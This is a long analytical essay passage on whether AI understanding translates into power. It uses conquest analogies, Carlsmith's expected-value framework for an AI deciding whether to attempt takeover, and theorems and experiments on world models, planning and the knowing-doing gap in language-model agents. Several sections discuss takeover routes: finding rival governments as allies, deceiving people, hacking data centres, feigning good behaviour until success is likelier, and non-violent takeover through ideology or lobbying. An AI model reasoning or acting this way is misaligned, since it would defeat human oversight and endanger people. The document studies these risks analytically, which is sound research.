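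Cortés also needed allies. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove his men out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Aztecs. Cortés besieged the capital the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose death led to a war between his sons. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won it when Pizarro arrived.

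Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), considers disease and divisions among the native peoples the factors that helped the conquerors most. He gives a smaller role to weapons, of which the steel sword was the most important. Weapons seem to have mattered most when Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa, whose attendants were largely unarmed. After critics stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption.

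In his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s without an epidemic to weaken his opponents. But he had better ships and cannon, and Portugal gained control of ports and trade routes more than of the large inland states.

The conquests do show that a newcomer can gain power through allies. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they had their own war to win, and an AI might find similar partners among rival governments or companies. That weakens Patel's objection, since an AI wouldn't need the trust of humanity as a whole. But the Spaniards, who were born no cleverer than the Aztecs, also had weapons and diseases that had developed over centuries elsewhere, and ships kept bringing them more men and supplies. An AI that started out on its makers' computers would have to get its equivalents from the society it was trying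 to defeat.

We also remember mainly the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. A leader deciding in 1527 whether to attempt a conquest like Cortés's would have been wrong to judge the odds by Cortés alone.

### An organization made of copies

Several readers of Patel's argument replied that an AI wouldn't need people to cooperate with it, because it could make a thousand copies of itself and give each one a different part of the job. A human leader, by contrast, has to recruit staff whose aims differ from the leader's. On this view, Patel is right that organizations win but wrong to contrast them with a single AI, which could itself be an organization.

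How much power the copies could gain depends on how much work they can do. Grace says that AIs that are together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could. The copies would also have to agree, but if each cares about its own survival, a thousand copies have a thousand different aims. They would still need computers and electricity, which humans own at first.

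Grace points out that much of the argument for AI risk also seems to apply to companies. A large company pursues goals that don't quite match the public's, can do far more than any one person, and tries to gain power. Yet governments mostly manage to contain the problems companies cause. Someone who thinks AI is different has to explain what restrains companies but wouldn't restrain AI.

One answer is that companies are made of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and a company that wanted to destroy humanity would have trouble hiring. Automating a firm would remove much of this protection. So although Patel presents automated firms as a more realistic prospect than a scheming superintelligence, they could still leave people with little control.

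Another reply to Patel is that dealing with people is a cognitive skill. Researchers call the Swedish psychologists' rating "noncognitive", but a man uses his brain to stay calm, read an interviewer and seem responsible. Machines could learn to do these things too. An AI could also hold a private conversation with every voter in a country, which no human politician can do.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to be brilliant at science and permanently bad at politics. But persuasion depends on the other person, who may know that the speaker is an AI and discount what it says. Grace imagines AIs that speak very persuasively but gain little power, because everyone understands what they want. Social skill would help an AI win authority over time, but it wouldn't immediately give the AI a president's legal powers.

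### How an AI's choices change when takeover is hard

If power is hard to get, then an AI may decide not to try for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He assumes an AI that can make plans and stick to them, thinks of taking over as an option, and cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Such an AI would weigh five things:

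- how satisfied it would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value the world it controlled afterwards
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

Carlsmith treats the decision as roughly a matter of expected value. If S is the value of the best peaceful option, W the value of a successful takeover, C the cost of the steps along the way, F the value of failing and p the chance of success, then the AI should attempt a takeover when

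p(W − C) + (1 − p)F > S

Suppose S is 60, W is 100, C is 10 and F is 0. The AI then needs a chance of success above 60/90, or 67%. The next table changes one of these made-up numbers at a time.

| Change | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Peaceful option worth 80, not 60 | 89% |
| Steps along the way cost 30, not 10 | 86% |
| Failure worth −100, not 0 | 84% |
| Takeover worth 10,000, not 100 | 0.6% |

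Carlsmith argues that the best-known arguments for AI risk, including Bostrom's, assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. In that case, most of the formula stops mattering. The AI can ignore how bad failure would be because it won't fail. If it dislikes lying, it can take over without lying. To have a reason to take over, it only has to like the result slightly better than its best alternative.

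His example is an AI from Bostrom's book that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. If a takeover attempt has even a 1% chance of ending with the paperclip destroyed, the attempt makes things worse by the AI's own standards, so the example works only if a takeover carries almost no risk.

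An AI's dislikes also matter more when it has fewer routes to power. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, developers might prevent the attempt by training it to avoid both. Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares the AI with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to leave her normal life and hide abroad. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money, how she feels about stealing and how much she fears prison. Societies discourage theft both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks developers should use both approaches with AI, and complains that researchers concentrate too much on perfecting one or the other.

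This reasoning is weakest in the last row of the table. An AI that cared enormously about the result would gamble on a tiny chance of success, and people may not be able to tell how much it cares. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework expects an AI to place almost no value on the peaceful options people offer it, because its values would hardly overlap with theirs. The peaceful option may also include waiting for better odds. An AI with a 30% chance of success today and a 90% chance next year has a good reason to behave well until then.

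Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, is more hopeful. He argues that war is expensive and risky even for powerful agents, since both people and other AIs would fight back. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn money lawfully and buy a huge number of them. It could do this only if people let AIs own money and enforced their contracts. Some of the rights that Grace suggests people could withhold might therefore make peaceful cooperation more attractive to an AI, while also giving it more resources to use if it later stopped cooperating.

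A third commenter argues that a takeover doesn't have to be violent or illegal either. AIs might spread a new ideology until people willingly serve them, or bribe politicians to legalize factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett had already conceded that his argument didn't cover people voluntarily handing over control, but he considered boiling the oceans both violent and unlawful. The commenter replied that the AIs could lobby legally instead of paying bribes.

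Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He is less confident about avoiding a world in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. Companies and governments could create that world without any conflict, by giving AIs more and more of their work because the AIs do it well.

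## Does an accurate model of the world imply competent action? The mathematics

The arguments about power depend on the AI already having a good plan. Whether an accurate world model is enough to produce one is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate world model. This doesn't imply the converse, that an AI with an accurate world model will be good at achieving goals.

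### From competence to a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a world with a finite number of states, where an agent has at least two actions to choose from. Each action moves the world from one state to another with a fixed probability. For example, if a robot pushes a stiff door, the door might open 30% of the time. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

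The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. Each sub-goal has to happen now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers measure the agent's competence:

- Goal depth, written n, is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle reliably.
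- Failure rate, written δ, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, on every goal up to depth n.

The proof shows how to extract an agent's world model by offering it choices. Suppose we want to find out how often the door opens, and the robot has a red button and a blue button that do nothing. We tell the robot to press one button and then push the door ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change the door's odds, so it does best by betting on the more likely result. If the door opens 30% of the time, the odds are as follows.

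| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches to red when k reaches 3, so we estimate that the door opens 3 times in 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least 90% as likely to win as the better one. That never happens in this table, so this robot must also switch at 3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so our estimate would be less precise.

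Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each push. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state gives a complete world model. If P is the true probability, the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201, so making the goals four times as deep roughly halves it. Even a poor agent has to know a lot if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound still falls to 0.053 at a depth of 1,801.

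The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 201, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times P, so an agent could meet this standard of competence while treating a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible.

Agents that look only one step ahead don't need a world model. If two drugs work equally often, a doctor who always prescribes the first is following a perfect policy, whether both drugs work 5% of the time or 95%, so nobody could learn the odds by watching the doctor. Richens and colleagues use a case like this to prove that an observer may be unable to learn anything about the probabilities from the choices of a perfect one-step agent.

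### What the theorem assumes

The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The probabilities never change, which rules out opponents who learn. The agent sees the complete state of the world, follows a fixed rule without randomness, and has no deadline for goals it must "eventually" reach. A conflict between an AI and humanity would break most of these assumptions.

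Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Someone patient enough could work out the probabilities from what the agent does, but the agent might not use a model to plan.

They tested their method on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. With goals of depth 50, the method still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.16 for the least experienced agents and 0.03 for the most experienced. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model and leaves open whether agents built in other ways would form one.

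### The 2026 refinements

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state of the world. If an agent acts partly at random, its failure rate has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons could always do at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door.

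Simpler questions are also enough, such as asking the robot to choose between the door opening once and staying shut several times in a row. Suppose the best possible robot would bet on seven failures rather than one opening, but on one opening rather than eight failures. Then P is below (1 − P)⁷ and above (1 − P)⁸, which puts it between about 0.188 and 0.203. With questions like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

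In the result for agents with limited sight, even an agent that sees nothing can do as well as possible on these goals by wandering at random, as long as it knows the odds well enough to press the right button at the start. Wandering works because the agent has no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the original theorem's conditions for very deep goals. They proved that if an agent chooses actions based only on its current state and goal, and is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent exceed it. This is because small shortfalls compound across steps. Suppose the best method succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the agent's method 98% of the time. Over 100 steps, the agent succeeds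 36% as often as the best possible agent, and over 500 steps, less than 1% as often.

Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. If the agent passes, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In their procedure, n is the number of attempts, such as pushes of the door. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, 25 attempts give a bound of 0.055, about half the original theorem's 0.105 for the same goal. But the new bound can't fall below 0.031 at that failure rate, while the original keeps shrinking as goals get deeper. The test also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent's model but can't replace measuring the world.

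In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent had succeeded, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Its model was accurate in only some parts of the maze.

These results imply that anyone who expects an AI to be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks must also expect it to know a great deal about how those tasks work. They also imply that if some part of the world is too hard to model, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks there.

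### A world model supplies neither a goal nor a plan

Planning means working out what to do from a world model and a goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses separate symbols for the probabilities that describe how the world changes, the reward function that defines success, and the policy by which the agent chooses its actions. The probabilities don't determine the reward function, which agrees with Hume's view that knowledge doesn't supply aims.

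Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model contains enough information to find good policies for any well-defined goal. But finding them may take more computing power than anyone has.

Chess is the clearest example, because its rules are already a complete model of the game, as *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes. A child who has just learned the rules has as accurate a model of the board as Magnus Carlsen. The rules even determine the best move, which one could in principle find by working backwards from every possible ending. But the computer scientist John Tromp estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer checking a billion billion positions per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to check them all.

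Complexity theory studies how computing time grows with the size of a problem. Ordinary chess comes in only one size, so theorists study generalized chess, in which the board and the number of pieces can grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete if no rule ends long games in a draw. This means that an algorithm can decide it in exponential time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Generalized chess therefore has none either, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

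Planning can be hard without an opponent too. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) considers an agent that can see where its next few moves would lead. If the agent sees one step ahead, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, but if it sees two or more, the problem is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is still an open question. The extra foresight can't make the agent's best possible result worse, since the agent could ignore it, but finding the best way to use it is much harder.

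*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) covers planning problems that come with an explicit program for computing the result of every move. It proves that if an AI never gives a wrong answer, and people can rely on that, it must sometimes say "don't know" about an impossible task even though a short proof of the impossibility exists. The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that occasionally guesses wrong, as every human planner does.

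### When perfect predictions barely help

*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a planner's predictions are perfect. The planner had to reach a situation shown in a picture, in one task by moving through a doorway into another room and in another by pushing a block to a target. It generated 300 short sequences of actions, predicted where each would lead, kept the 30 best and generated new sequences similar to those. It repeated this 30 times before acting.

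The researchers then replaced the planner's learned world model with the simulator itself and changed nothing else. In a separate test, they kept the learned model and added an "intuition model" that had learned from demonstrations which actions looked promising.

| Planner | Success, doorway | Success, block |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Perfect predictions | 85.5% | 76.8% |
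| Learned world model and intuition | 99.2% | 94.7% |

Perfect predictions didn't help in the doorway task, and they helped less than intuition with the block. With perfect predictions, the planner could have identified a good plan, but when it failed, it usually hadn't generated one. In 86 of its 87 failures in the doorway task and 127 of its 139 failures with the block, none of the sequences the researchers checked would have reached the goal.

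Suppose an agent has five possible actions at each of ten steps, which gives about 9.8 million possible sequences. If only one of them works, 9,000 random guesses have less than a 0.1% chance of including it, however well the agent can judge each guess. Gao and colleagues tested only two tasks with one search budget, and a planner with more computing time would presumably have found more of the answers. But each extra step multiplies the number of sequences, so adding computing time alone soon becomes impractical.

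### Why hard problems still have excellent players

Computers play superb chess anyway. A hardness theorem is about the worst case. For generalized chess, it means that no algorithm can quickly solve every position on boards of every size. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing than the worst case requires. A chess program can also win without playing perfectly, as long as it plays better than its opponent.

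Programs save most of the work by ignoring moves that don't matter. A player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking eight turns ahead means considering about 2.3 trillion sequences. But once a program finds a reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it always happened to examine the best moves first, this shortcut would reduce the total to about 3 million.

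Programs can also learn which positions are promising. DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, and AlphaZero learned the rest by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as the version of Stockfish it defeated.

Accepting a slightly imperfect answer can make a problem much easier. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an AI that gets credit only for the best of several attempts. Computing the exact value of a plan in this setting is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. But an algorithm can find a plan within any chosen margin of the best one, in time that grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks.

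So the difficulty of planning is no reason to expect people to beat an AI. People face the same limits, and an AI that found better approximations would still have the advantage. But we can't infer from how well an AI knows the rules that it would find better approximations. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and Gao and colleagues' planner needed demonstrations.

Someone who expects understanding to bring victory can reply that an agent can practise inside a good world model. An AI that understood governments well enough could rehearse a takeover as AlphaZero rehearsed chess. This is a strong reply, but AlphaZero practised with the exact rules, while an AI would have to practise with an approximation of how people behave. That approximation would need to be accurate in the strange situations a takeover would create, and the AI would have little data about those.

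Searching for the best plan also tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans that are all worthless, and its estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best will seem to be worth about 3.2 points. The more plans the AI considers, the more it is likely to overrate the one it chooses, unless it checks its plans against reality along the way.

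### What AIXI adds to perfect prediction

AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong used in his case for the orthogonality thesis, shows that prediction alone lacks a way to choose actions. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, built AIXI by combining an older theory of prediction with an older theory of decision.

The theory of prediction is Solomonoff induction. It covers every computer program that could be producing the agent's observations. Like Bengio's Scientist AI, it halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, then gives more weight to programs that predict well. Suppose the observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and a 1,000-bit program gives the true probability of each. The expected squared errors in Solomonoff's predictions add up to no more than about 347, even if the string goes on forever, so the average error shrinks towards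 zero.

Decision theory turns these predictions into actions through an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)]

h is everything that has happened so far, e is what the agent might observe next, and r(e) is the reward that comes with it. The sum runs over every possible observation. V(h) is the most reward the agent can expect from now until some chosen end point.

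For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching an office. If it takes the stairs, it has a 60% chance of getting there, which is worth 6 points. It could first lose 1 point by looking at a map, which has a 50% chance of showing a lift. The lift would get it there 90% of the time. Looking at the map is worth −1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6, or 6.5 points, so the robot looks first, even if it has no curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores for the same reason, and stops once it no longer expects to gain by exploring.

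Only P in the equation comes from prediction. The designer has to choose the reward r and decide how far into the future to count it. If the designer replaced r with −r, an agent with the same perfect predictor would try to minimize the original reward.

The rest of the equation is computation, but far too much to carry out. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. No computer can run the predictor exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce its next output or run forever without doing so. Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, and it does better than any other agent limited to time t and space l. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. If l were only 100 bits, about 12 letters of text, that would be roughly 10³⁰ times t.

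Practical versions have to approximate both parts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one that combines a simplified predictor with a search that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

Predicting and planning overlap more than this suggests. Zhu points out that a policy can itself be a prediction of which action comes next, given the situation and the task. An AI that could predict Carlsen's moves could play like Carlsen with hardly any search. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that the predictor in AIXI could in principle take over most of the planning. But the computation still has to be done at some point. Carlsen did his over many years, and an AI that only predicted his moves would repeat his mistakes.

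The same is true of Armstrong's Oracle. If it can answer "Which plan would win?", it has already done the planning. "Deep understanding" can mean knowing how the world works or knowing everything that follows from how the world works. An AI with the second kind would have good plans as soon as it had a goal, but accurate predictions from moment to moment provide only the first kind.

Even AIXI has no guarantee of winning. It earns the highest expected reward on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, but another agent could do better in a particular world. AIXI is also limited to the actions available to it. If all it could do was switch a lamp on and off, it could use its perfect planning only to decide when to switch the lamp. In Hutter's original theory, AIXI isn't part of the world it models, so it can't properly consider that somebody might unplug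 the computer it runs on. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their world.

AIXI also has no knowing-doing gap, because by definition it always takes the action it has calculated to be best. Real AI agents don't always do so.

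## Experiments on AI agents that judge correctly and act badly

Researchers first measured the knowing-doing gap in AI agents with small games in which the researchers could calculate the right move. They have since built longer tasks, in which the agent also has to infer what is happening from incomplete evidence.

### Bandit problems

In a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, a player chooses among several buttons that pay out different amounts on average. The player doesn't know the averages and has a limited number of presses. Sticking with the button that has paid best so far earns something now, but the player may never find a better one.

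A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives a bonus to buttons that the player has rarely tried. In its best-known form, each button's score is

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. Suppose that after ten presses, the red button has paid 0.6 on average over eight presses and the blue one 0.4 over two. Red scores 1.36 and blue scores 1.92, so the player should press blue. A button that the player has never pressed beats both, because the bonus grows without limit as n approaches zero.

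Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) gave this problem to Gemma 2 27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 presses in each of 64 games. They counted the model as "knowing" if the button it scored highest really had the highest score. They counted a press as optimal if the model chose that button, and as greedy if it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

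The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it reasoned correctly, it still made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%, though the paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. Under these definitions, the two choices differ only when the best button is one the model has never pressed. So the model's main mistake was to calculate that it should try a new button and then press a familiar one. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

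Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the payouts that followed from their own reasoning. After training, the 2-billion model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, but still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons that model tried from about 50% to 70%. Models that imitated examples of UCB play did about as well as UCB itself. The researchers didn't train the 27-billion model this way, so we don't know how far training would have closed the gap between its 87% and 21%.

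These models were all small and date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best models. The effect of training is more informative. *PaperGuide* (2026) adds a little evidence that this effect can carry over from one task to another. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read scientific papers efficiently, then gave it a version of the bandit test with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the model they started from. But random pressing would be right a third of the time, and both models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17% of steps, so their main problem was still working out which button was right.

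### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model's written reasoning may not match the information it uses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) therefore looked at activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict a fact from the activations, to estimate what an opponent was likely to do. The language models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

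In one set of games, a model and its opponent each repeatedly chose A or B, and the opponent chose A with a fixed but hidden probability. Suppose the model's activations imply a 70% chance that the opponent will play A. If the opponent plays A, the model earns 2 points for playing A and 5 for playing B. If the opponent plays B, the model earns 6 points for playing A and 1 for playing B. Playing A would earn an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.2 points, and playing B would earn an average of 3.8, so the model should play B.

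For all three models probed, acting on the decoded belief in this way would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, scored about a third of the way from random to perfect play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The models fell short partly because of a trivial habit of answering "A". When A was the better action, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was better.

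The gap was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned when the researchers added a third action.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied how models decide whether to use a tool or answer unaided. They counted a tool as necessary if the particular model couldn't reliably solve the problem without it. Across four models, the decision didn't match the need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. These percentages combine cases where a model didn't recognize that it needed help with cases where it recognized the need and still didn't act.

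### STOCKTAKE's 26-week supply task

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is designed to separate those two failures over a long series of decisions. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Six things can go wrong, and the agent sees only their symptoms.

| Hidden factor | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Sales surge or decline | Weekly sales and a rough forecast |
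| Supplier | Orders arrive incomplete or not at all | A scorecard that looks one level better than the truth |
| Freight rates | Prices rise to four times normal | An unreliable price index |
| Port | Congestion or customs delays arrivals | How many days ships wait for a berth |
| Quality | About 6% of units are defective | An inspection grade |
| Canal | The Suez route closes | Ship counts, which fall equally in a false alarm and in the first week of a closure |

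A random number fixes all of these events before the agent starts, and nothing the agent does can change them, so different agents can face the same 26 weeks. The agent must explain its decision in writing every week, and a separate language model lists the problems the agent identifies in its explanation.

The prices make the decisions difficult. Suppose the importer has empty shelves, expects to sell 20 units next week and has 20 units on a ship due by then. The wait for a berth has just jumped from one day to ten. If the port holds the ship for a week, the importer will miss 20 sales at a cost of $20 each, or $400. It could fly in 20 units, the weekly maximum, at $15 each, or $300. This would save $100 if the ship is delayed. If the ship arrives on time, the extra units can replace a later sea shipment that would have cost $80, so the importer would lose $220. Flying them in is therefore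 worthwhile if the chance of a delay is above about 69%.

The agent also has to decide whether to order more by sea. Shipping 20 units costs $80 at the normal rate, plus $1 per unit for each week in transit, so about $140 for a three-week voyage. If the port holds them for a week, at a further $3 per unit, the total rises to $200, which is still half the cost of missing 20 sales. An agent that notices congestion should therefore usually keep ordering, even though waiting for the port to clear might seem more prudent.

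### The reference policy and the skill scale

In STOCKTAKE, Deb and Krishnan measure how well an agent acts on its information by comparing it with a reference policy that gets only the same weekly observations as the agent. Earlier tests of this kind often used a reference program with access to hidden facts, so an agent might fall short simply because it had less information.

The policy uses them to update the probability of each hidden state. For example, when the canal is at heightened risk, it has a 50% chance of moving to a real closure and a 20% chance of moving to a false alarm. Either would make the ship counts crash. If the policy gives a 100% probability that the canal was at heightened risk last week, and the counts then crash, it calculates the chance of a real closure as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tests a short list of actions in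 each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring the stock, including units in transit, up to about 93. The agent's skill score is

(cost of the simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of the simple rule − reference policy's cost)

An agent scores 0 if it does no better than the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference policy. In one 26-week episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude saved $562 relative to the simple rule, compared with $2,169 for the reference policy, so it scored 0.26.

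Deb and Krishnan ran four models through 50 episodes each in July 2026. They left one episode out of the skill scores because the simple rule beat the reference policy there.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
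| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at detecting problems, and usually identified them in the week they began. The two lowest-scoring models were slightly faster than the others, but on average they spent more than a simple rule that didn't detect problems at all. DeepSeek beat that rule in most episodes, but some very expensive ones lowered its mean score.

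### Doing too little and paying too much

Agents can diagnose a problem correctly and then make opposite kinds of mistakes in responding to it. In the episode where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, it noticed the port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped a sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it judged the 104 units in transit to be enough. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. It went four weeks in a row without stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week, while the reference policy kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared.

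DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in units and ordered another 80 when it already had 117 in transit. At normal demand, that was nearly ten weeks of supply. The canal soon reopened, but DeepSeek had to keep paying for these measures and finished with a score of −1.45.

One model can make both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine of the scored episodes, and in each it spent more on air freight than the entire gap between its result and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overpaying to fix real problems.

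Deb and Krishnan think that GPT-5.4 tends to do too little. For example, it never ordered an inspection in 63% of the episodes with serious quality problems, even though it mentioned the problems. The prices make this example less convincing, because GPT-5.4 was often right not to order one. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of defects. In a typical batch of 20 units with 6% defective, it would catch fewer than one on average. Each defective unit costs $15 to rework and might also cause a missed sale worth $20, so the inspection would save at most about $29, which is less than its price.

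Running out of stock is also an imperfect measure of inaction. In the episodes with long port congestion, the models ran out in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. But across all episodes, they ran out roughly twice as often in weeks when they had identified a problem as in weeks when they had missed one. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to deal with, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier.

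### Did the models know enough?

Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy has one advantage over the agents. It has the true probabilities that govern the hidden events, while the language models have only a description in words. For example, the policy uses the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested the next week, up to a limit of eight weeks, but Claude Sonnet 5 had to guess how likely that was.

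The test counts a problem as detected once the agent names it, but an agent can correctly say that the port is congested and still be badly wrong about how long the congestion will last. When Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its order in the hope that things would improve, it made a poor forecast as well as a poor decision. So agents score below 1 partly because they lack knowledge.

The advantage can't explain scores below zero, because the simple rule doesn't use those probabilities. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have spent less on average by ignoring their largely correct diagnoses and ordering by a fixed formula. This is the best evidence in STOCKTAKE that noticing what is wrong can fail to help. The evidence comes from one kind of business and a single run of each model per episode, though differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

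### What reasoning changes in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a much simpler world in more detail. gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI had released publicly, had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid with walls. It could see the whole map at every step. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and compared the model's choice after reasoning with its choice when forced to answer at once.

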